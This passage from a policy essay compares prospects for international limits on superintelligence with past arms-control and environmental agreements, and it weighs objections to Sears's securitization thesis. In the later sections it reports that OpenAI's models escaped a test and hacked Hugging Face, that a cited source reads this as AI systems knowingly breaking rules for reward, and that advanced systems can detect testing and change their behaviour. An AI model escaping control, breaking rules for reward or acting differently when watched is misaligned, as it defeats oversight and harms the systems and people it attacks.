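In all three agreements, the great powers gave up fairly little and had a substitute for it. The United States kept its nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, chemical companies were developing new refrigerants, and both superpowers could offer their allies protection in place of a bomb. The atomic bomb had no substitute in 1946, and fossil fuels had none at a similar price for most of the time since 1992.

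When a treaty requires little national sacrifice, officials do not have to choose between humanity's interests and their nation's, so people who hold either framing can support it. A substitute for the banned product reduces the sacrifice and also divides the opposition, since companies that sell the substitute gain from the ban. Clean energy may soon test this, because China makes most of the world's solar panels and so has a commercial reason to want other countries to burn less coal. If emissions fall mainly because solar power is cheap, cost probably mattered more than fear all along.

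Domestic opponents were also weaker in the successful cases, at least where we can see them. This is probably not a separate cause, because people fight less hard to keep something less valuable.

The superpowers also wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected nuclear weapons to spread, and they formed a tacit partnership to stop this. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Only four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) ever built them, and South Africa later gave its weapons up.

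All three agreements date from 1968 to 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other or soon would be able to. If neither side can win outright, neither gives up a victory by accepting a limit on both. But parity did not help at first. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, and *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* treats it as the event that ended the chance for a central atomic authority. The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission three years later. Parity may help only after both governments have accepted that they can't escape it. Three agreements from the same two decades could also share many other causes.

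Expert agreement does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Climate scientists agree more than experts did in most of the other cases, yet governments have done far less than they recommend. By contrast, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

Ease of checking doesn't separate the successes from the failures either. Governments accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspectors, and they have failed on climate even though fuel statistics make large-scale cheating fairly visible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that countries accepted burdensome inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. That may be partly right, but the great powers did not have to open their weapons plants. According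 to an extract from the Asterisk article in the history magazine Bunk, the treaty at first lacked effective verification, and France and China declined to join.

Checking matters more when cheating could win the contest. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination problems, includes a formula that shows why. Suppose a government gains 8 by cheating for one year, but if the others catch it, the agreement collapses and it loses 32 in every later year. If it gives each year 90 per cent of the weight of the year before, the later years together count nine times as much as the year it cheats. The threat of collapse then deters cheating if the chance of detection is above about 3 per cent.

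Now suppose that cheating successfully would probably settle the rivalry, so the government gives each year only 20 per cent of the weight of the year before. All later years together then count for a quarter as much as this one, and inspectors would have to catch every violation. A treaty on missiles, which take years to change the balance of power, can survive fairly weak inspection, but a treaty on superintelligence might not.

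Six cases cannot establish sufficient conditions for success, and one of these six has no outcome yet. If each of the six conditions is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and the table contains at most five with a known result. Even if every rating had been decided by coin toss, there would be about a one in six chance that at least one condition matched all five results. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how the cases ended, which can bias the ratings. But a single failure can refute a claim of sufficiency, and climate change shows that expert agreement and fairly easy checking are not enough, even together.

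### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Missile defence is harder to explain by saying that the rivals gave up little, because many officials on both sides valued it highly. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing rockets to shoot down incoming missiles in the 1960s. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they limited themselves to two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site, and two years later they cut this to one site each.

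Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with a shared theory of how something works and what to do about it. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so leaders had no experience to judge by. They had to rely on abstract models built by a fairly small group of physicists, economists and strategists.

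The group's main idea was that missile defence could make war more likely. Suppose one country could destroy most of its rival's missiles in a surprise attack and shoot down the few that remained. In a crisis it might be tempted to strike first. Knowing this, the rival would either build many more missiles or plan to fire early. Each country was therefore safer if the other could be confident of hitting back, which meant leaving its own cities exposed.

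Some of these experts took posts in the Kennedy administration, and others argued the point with Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on nuclear dangers that began in 1957. In June 1967 McNamara put the case to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought a government was plainly moral to defend its people. Five years later the Soviet government signed the treaty. By Adler's account, the American government had chosen the experts' ideas, which had spread to the Soviet Union, as the basis for negotiation.

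Adler's explanation is stronger on the American side, where we know much more about who persuaded whom. Moscow also had plainer reasons to sign, since it expected American defences to outperform its own. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of this treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage. American officials who rejected the experts' theory could still see an advantage in limiting Soviet defences. In 1969 the Senate had come within one vote of blocking the American system, so Washington may have given up defences that Congress would soon have stopped funding.

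The treaty fits Sears's argument poorly, because both governments kept the national framing throughout. The experts persuaded officials that their own country's safety depended on the rival's confidence, an argument more likely to persuade a defence ministry than an appeal to the survival of the species. They also had more than ten years, jobs inside the government and Soviet colleagues to argue with, whereas Bohr had only a few meetings in 1944.

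An agreement of this kind lasts only as long as the calculation behind it holds. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it was far stronger than Russia and wanted defences against smaller countries. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, wrote that nuclear cooperation more generally has broken down in recent years, partly because the United States, Russia and China now compete as three peers.

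### A threat that ranks above rivalry

Leaders would find it easier to agree if a common danger worried them more than their other quarrels. Many regional conflicts became secondary to the Cold War in this way. Greece and Turkey had fought each other repeatedly, but both joined NATO in 1952 because they feared the Soviet Union more. Their dispute continued, and Greece left NATO's military command for six years after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, but neither country changed sides.

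In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver introduced the concept of macrosecuritisation partly to describe how one threat can rank above other conflicts. If AI came to rank above the rivalry between the United States and China, the two governments would still argue over Taiwan and tariffs, but they would try to contain each argument so that it didn't interfere with controlling AI.

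But somebody has to maintain the ranking. The United States gave Greece and Turkey weapons, money and protection, and could threaten to withhold them. Washington and Beijing could put the same kind of pressure on smaller countries that tried to build a dangerous AI system. No government has such power over those two, so they would have to maintain the ranking themselves.

Great powers have set aside their rivalries to fight a common enemy. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union put defeating Hitler ahead of their distrust of one another from 1941 to 1945, and their alliance broke down soon after his defeat. Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly in 1987 that countries would quickly forget their differences if they faced a threat from another planet.

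Superintelligence might make a more convincing common enemy than a warhead or a gas, because if it escaped human control and pursued its own goals, it would resemble Reagan's aliens more closely than anything else in the table does. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that runaway AI may come to worry leaders even more than the threat of nuclear annihilation did. But an escaped system would have come from one side's data centre, and the other side's government might mistake it for a weapon.

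In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones argues that the humanity framing can succeed on nuclear weapons only if it overwhelms the case for deterrence. He rates the chances of global nuclear control as marginal while great-power competition is growing again. The agreements of 1968, 1972 and 1987 did not meet his standard. To the extent that they succeeded, they did so because both framings supported them. The humanity framing needs to outweigh rivalry mainly when states would lose a lot by restraining themselves.

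### Whether disasters help

People who have given up on persuading governments sometimes hope that a disaster will change governments' minds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the responses to the September 11 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis as signs that very large threats can lead to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

The Cuban crisis is the better example, because the rivals themselves were the danger. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both leaders had at times lost control of events, as when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane at the height of the crisis without Moscow's permission. Negotiators had also been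 discussing a test ban since 1958, so a step that required fairly little of either side was ready. But the Soviet Union also spent the rest of the decade rapidly building missiles, partly so that it would never have to back down like that again.

Covid-19 hardened rivalry between countries even though it threatened all of them, killed millions of people and gave the United States and China an obvious common interest. Donald Trump blamed China for the virus and announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, which he accused of favouring Beijing. China restricted Australian exports after Australia asked for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins. The UN Security Council took until July 2020 to support a ceasefire in the world's wars during the emergency, because Washington and Beijing could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization.

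Blame may explain much of the difference. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both taken risks over Cuba, and after the September 11 attacks the great powers could all condemn a group that none of them supported. The pandemic began in China, where officials had withheld information, and the United States had an election in 2020.

An AI accident would probably look more like the pandemic, since it would start in a particular company's laboratory. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is mildly encouraging, because the two governments agreed on an incident channel two months later. But nothing public shows that the escape persuaded them. An accident also has to be serious enough to frighten leaders and small enough to leave them able to respond, and nobody can count on getting one like that.

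### How AI compares

AI already has clear economic value. The National Institute for Public Policy reports that the US Commerce Department dropped a rule on advanced chip exports in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Washington has since tightened controls aimed at China, but the episode shows it was reluctant to give up sales even when it had a national interest in doing so.

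The military value of superintelligence is much less certain. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the winner of a race still could not safely attack the loser, and both would give up less than they think by holding back.

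Existing AI is a partial substitute for more powerful AI, especially if specialised systems can keep improving medicine or designing materials. Whether anything could replace superintelligence in war depends again on Fearon's argument. If nuclear weapons still deter a country that has superintelligence, they are the substitute for it, as they were for biological weapons.

Compliance with an international AI agreement would be hard to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends judging each method by whether it would withstand the most capable states. The main unknown is still how much a small, secret project could achieve. Military systems would be even harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes getting every country with advanced military AI to make it more transparent as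 a seemingly insurmountable hurdle for now.

The arms controllers of the 1960s had a theory of which weapons made a surprise attack more tempting. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence which AI systems do, and this is probably a bigger obstacle than the experts' disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint.

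Domestic opponents of limits are strong in the United States, while their influence in China is mostly hidden. The size of the American lead is also uncertain, and according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* tries to sum up such comparisons in a single index. It scores superintelligence at 3,981 and climate change and nuclear rivalry at 1,000 each, which makes AI look about four times as hard. The index rates five features of each problem from low to extreme, and each step counts ten times as much as the last. On a plain four-point scale, AI averages 3.6 and the other two 3.0. The ratings are one person's judgement. A larger shared loss from failure also raises the score, although the paper accepts that such a loss can make cooperation easier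 to sustain.

The military value of superintelligence is the unknown that would most change the AI row. If Fearon is right, Washington and Beijing are in something like Nixon's position in 1969, with a dangerous technology that would add little to the security their nuclear weapons already provide. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would let its owner find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines, their position is closer to that of 1946. Each government could study this question without waiting for an agreement, by testing how much its own AI improves its ability to find submarines.

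## Objections to the thesis

Sears's explanation fits the atomic bomb well but climate change badly. A critic could go further and argue that the explanation is empty, that it mistakes an effect for a cause, or that the warnings deserved to fail.

### Circular reasoning and few cases

Sears defines macrosecuritization failure partly as states responding too weakly to reduce the danger. A researcher who infers from that weak response alone that the national framing won has not shown that the framing caused it.

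Macrosecuritization failure leaves humanity less safe by definition, so people who apply Sears to AI add nothing if they say that it does. They need evidence for the earlier step, that the national framing causes states to respond too weakly. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 mostly for military and political reasons, which suggests that the national framing does not always have this effect.

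But researchers can judge how strong the humanity framing was from papers written before anyone knew the outcome, such as those for Nixon's review of biological weapons. With that kind of evidence, ten episodes can still be informative. Suppose someone read only such papers and picked the four episodes in which the framing looked strongest. There are 210 ways to pick four episodes from ten, so the chance of picking exactly Sears's four successes by luck is 1 in 210.

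Nobody has run that test, and the match would probably be imperfect. Rivalry explains little about three of the six failures: global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. National interests favoured some restraint in three of the four successes, and Belfield doubts that one of those, biological weapons, was a success.

The list also leaves out warnings that required little response from governments. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA because they feared creating new pathogens. Researchers largely complied, and the following year participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. Studying only warnings that needed a response from states makes states look decisive. Sears could answer that the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme took up the same techniques, so the scientists'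 restraint did not bind the people who most needed restraining.

Careless uses of the theory are circular, but careful ones can avoid this. The problem of case selection is harder to fix. Sears's ten episodes can support the claim that rivalry often matters, but they can't show how often.

### Interests instead of framing

Perhaps officials choose whichever framing suits their country's interests. They would talk about opportunity when their country leads in a technology and about danger when it is exposed to one, and the talk would change nothing. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz 2025) explains weak international rules without referring to any contest between framings.

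In this theory, governments struggle to agree while a technology is new because they don't know what it will do, so they disagree about what a treaty would be worth. A few countries also have most of the capacity to build it, so they want to keep the benefits while other countries worry about the harm. States with strong cyberwarfare capabilities, for example, are less inclined to accept controls on cyberweapons. Early agreements therefore tend to be declarations and guidelines.

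Both obstacles shrink as people learn more and the technology spreads. By then, however, industries, laws and early guidelines have developed around it. Governments make those guidelines binding but change little of what they require. Rabitz calls this sociotechnical lock-in. It resembles the argument in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, but applies to ordinary technologies as well as to those that could end civilization.

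Rabitz's main example is nuclear power. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led governments to adopt two conventions within a year, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them afterwards. Neither did anything to prevent accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 mostly turned existing technical guidelines into law, with weak rules on reporting and compliance. Rabitz argues that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would normally have produced bigger changes.

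For AI, he points to deep uncertainty about risks and benefits and to the concentration of research in a few places. That description fits 2026 well. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing closely resembles the convention on notification, and poorer countries want a share of the technology, which the leading countries would rather sell. All of this could happen even if no one feared "the Other" more than extinction.

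Lewis-Jones offers another explanation for nuclear weapons, based on ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A government that has relied on deterrence for decades may keep it even when giving it up would make the country safer. Like Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation based on time, this implies that an obstacle would remain even if the great powers became friends.

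The best reply is that interests depend on beliefs. Officials can't work out their country's interest in superintelligence until they decide whether its builder would control it. If the builder would lose control, building it is a bad idea even for the country in the lead. Rabitz accepts that ideas can help to form interests, and they should have most influence early on, when nobody knows what a technology is worth, which is also when his theory predicts that agreement will be hardest.

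Unequal capacities also do not explain why the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it had a monopoly to protect.

The two theories differ on what should happen as a rival catches up. Rabitz argues that countries with similar capacities want similar rules, so China's progress in AI should make agreement easier. Sears argues that a shifting balance of power makes agreement harder. The Soviet Union was catching up throughout the 1950s, and the superpowers agreed on almost no limits to their nuclear weapons until the 1960s. In 2026 Washington responded to China's progress by tightening the chip controls. Sears seems to be right about what happens while a rival is catching up, though Rabitz may be right about what happens afterward.

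Interests explain more than Sears allowed, especially for mature technologies such as coal power, whose benefits and drawbacks are well known. Framing probably has the most effect while a technology is new.

### Agreements between rivals

All four of the successes Sears identifies date from the Cold War, while at least half of the failures came after it. Relations between the great powers are therefore a rather poor predictor of the outcomes.

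Rivals have cooperated on more than arms control. From 1967 an American, Donald Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine. The disease had been killing perhaps two million people a year, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Both superpowers signed the two conventions that followed Chernobyl while they had tens of thousands of warheads ready for use against each other.

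Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells go further. They think the effect of a security claim depends less on whom it is meant to protect than on how people describe the threat and respond to it. A government worried about its own citizens might make AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would also protect people abroad. It might require better security to stop China from copying its best models, which would also keep them from terrorists. A government can take such steps before persuading any rival, so national measures might even lead to an international agreement. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, since governments gave them up for national reasons before negotiating the treaty.

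This objection is a serious challenge to Sears because it means the national framing could lead to safety. It also describes most of the useful things Washington did about AI in 2025 and 2026, such as testing models for their ability to help with cyberattacks.

But these measures and agreements required the rivals to give up little in their contest with each other. Eradicating smallpox weakened neither superpower, and the Soviet Union secretly developed the virus as a weapon anyway. After the superpowers first limited their missiles in 1972, the world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from roughly 40,000 that year to more than 60,000 in 1986. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty comes closest to a real sacrifice, but each government accepted it for its own security.

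Sears's defenders could say that the theory concerns rivalry over the specific issue, and that superpowers can be enemies in general without competing over smallpox. That is reasonable if they can identify such rivalry before they know whether the powers agreed. If they infer from an agreement that there was no rivalry, their reasoning is circular again.

So rivalry is not decisive by itself. A narrower claim survives, that rivalry blocks only agreements that would require a great power to give up something its leaders think could decide the contest. If so, Washington and Beijing should find it fairly easy to cooperate against terrorists who use AI, but very hard to limit superintelligence for as long as either government expects it to be decisive.

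### Whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race between the United States and China is largely an American invention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the real race to artificial general intelligence is among companies that are mostly American.

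*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written for Transformer by one of his co-authors, sets out much of the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, is about spreading AI through the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing also hasn't brought the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state programme would need.

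American companies have used the race with China to argue for government funding and against regulation. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

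China's public plans are weaker evidence of its intentions than they look. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules. Someone reading only published documents in 1943 would not have learned that the United States was building an atomic bomb. Still, a race to superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than plans.

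The events of 2026 support parts of both views. Donald Trump insists that the United States is winning, but his officials have disagreed about what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which makes the race a competition for customers. Washington has also let Nvidia sell fairly advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race for survival.

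Zhipu wants its next model to train itself, and Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Beijing's refusal doesn't prove that China's leaders are racing towards superintelligence, because a government with no interest in it would also refuse if it suspected a trick. But it is now hard to say that China is not competing at all.

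Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is fairly accurate about the Chinese government's stated aims, at least until early 2026, but it was never true of Washington. Senior officials under Joe Biden told Axios in private that they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. Even if nobody in Beijing had agreed that there was a race, the Americans' belief in one would have prevented a consensus, which needs both governments.

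If the race began largely as a story, that supports Sears against critics who think framing only reflects interests. It also means people could have told a different story, though doing so gets harder as the race becomes real. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the new American plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

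Legal scholars writing in Lawfare also object to the race metaphor, arguing that others quickly copy advances in AI, so a lead may not last. If it doesn't, a national lead is less valuable than governments suppose and would give a country less time for caution than defenders of such a lead hope.

### Whether the danger is real

If superintelligence is impossible or harmless, governments were right to ignore the warnings, and it is wrong to call that a failure. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes roughly this case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which calls the idea an illusion that distorts and distracts policy. Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), a summary of an earlier version, lists the beliefs he considers mistaken: that a machine could have general intelligence like ours, that it would have humanlike goals and a wish to survive,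 and that its superior ability to calculate would give it power over the world.

Mueller's argument about general intelligence has held up worst. The same model can now write software, do research mathematics and hold a persuasive conversation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2026 paper reporting that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. Mueller may still be right that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can keep accumulating, since AI's abilities are uneven. But a system much better than people at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it was poor at other things.

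Mueller's warning about humanlike goals is sounder, but less comforting than it seems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Training had taught the models to get results, and breaking the rules was a way to get them, so the incident can be explained without supposing that they wanted freedom. A system could also resist being switched off without wanting to survive.

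Testing may not settle the matter, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, the economist Rogoff (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning that winning the race will matter little if the race creates hazards no country can contain.

The remaining question is how much power intelligence gives. Sceptics point out that a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. No AI system has taken over an army or a government, and a successful attack on one company falls far short of that. Those who fear superintelligence reply that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to keep it running. Evidence from today's systems can't settle the question, because both sides are talking about much more capable ones.

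In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They could be wrong, but to dismiss the danger, a critic has to show that it is very unlikely, not just find weak points in the argument for it.

Governments might want limits on AI even if Mueller were entirely right. In the race game described earlier, a race is worth −20 to each government even with no chance of catastrophe, compared with 0 if neither races. Both would be better off with an agreement, although each would be tempted to break it. This result assumes that losing the race does a government more harm than winning does it good.

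Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* repeats the complaint that warnings about AI as a threat to all humanity distract from present harms, citing inadequate laws on labour and algorithmic surveillance. But Congress has been slow to regulate AI of any kind.

Mueller's objection is considerably weaker than it was in 2024, but there is still real doubt about how much an extremely intelligent system could do. That doubt affects whether the governments' inaction is regrettable. It matters less to Sears's account of why they did not act, although rivalry is not needed to explain why officials who share Mueller's view ignored the warnings.

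### The harm that success could do

If instead the warnings are correct and governments accept them, somebody has to decide what humanity's survival requires. Hobson and Corry fear that this will be a small security elite in already powerful countries, pursuing "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply.

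Critics of the "all humanity" framing also point out that Europeans who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization often left out the people they called savages, and used the claim to justify violence against them. Even when it includes everyone, talk of a single endangered humanity can hide that a few countries created the danger and that others are more exposed to it.

The most extreme proposal Hobson and Corry discuss is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom asked how civilization could survive a future technology that let small groups destroy it, and described worldwide surveillance with police ready to intervene before anyone could act. AI could push governments in that direction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors enforcing a halt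 might then have to watch anyone with a good computer, instead of the perhaps dozen companies they would need to watch now.

Enforcing a halt to AI development could lead to violence. A government might bomb a foreign data centre because it believed the centre threatened everyone, or use that claim as a pretext for crippling a rival. A halt might also leave two governments in charge of the most powerful AI in the world, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left a few countries with nuclear weapons.

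Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, writing in the *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, would rather treat AI as a risk to manage than as a threat. Calling something a threat usually means naming an adversary and asking for urgent, exceptional action, while managing a risk involves years of monitoring and maintaining safety margins. In time, AI could become an ordinary political subject in which governments weigh safety against other goods. Because this approach does not need an enemy, rivals should find it easier to share.

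They admit that managing risks has drawbacks too. It can make people feel permanently insecure and teach them to monitor themselves. It also depends on trust and transparency between governments, which are scarce when great powers are rivals.

Ordinary risk management works best when people can learn from accidents. Aviation became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. This approach is probably better than talk of survival for dealing with bias, fraud and most misuse of AI. But it may be too slow for a system that its developers could not correct or stop, because people might not get a second chance if they lost control of superintelligence.

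The national framing also risks concentrating power, since a race could lead to a coup, according to Katzke and Futerman. Hobson and Corry's criticism is therefore most useful as advice on how to write an agreement. Governments could limit the agreement to the largest training runs, give countries without advanced AI a vote on how inspectors use their powers, and make those powers expire unless members renew them. The expiry date would be the hardest part to keep, because anyone who thinks the danger is permanent will want permanent powers.
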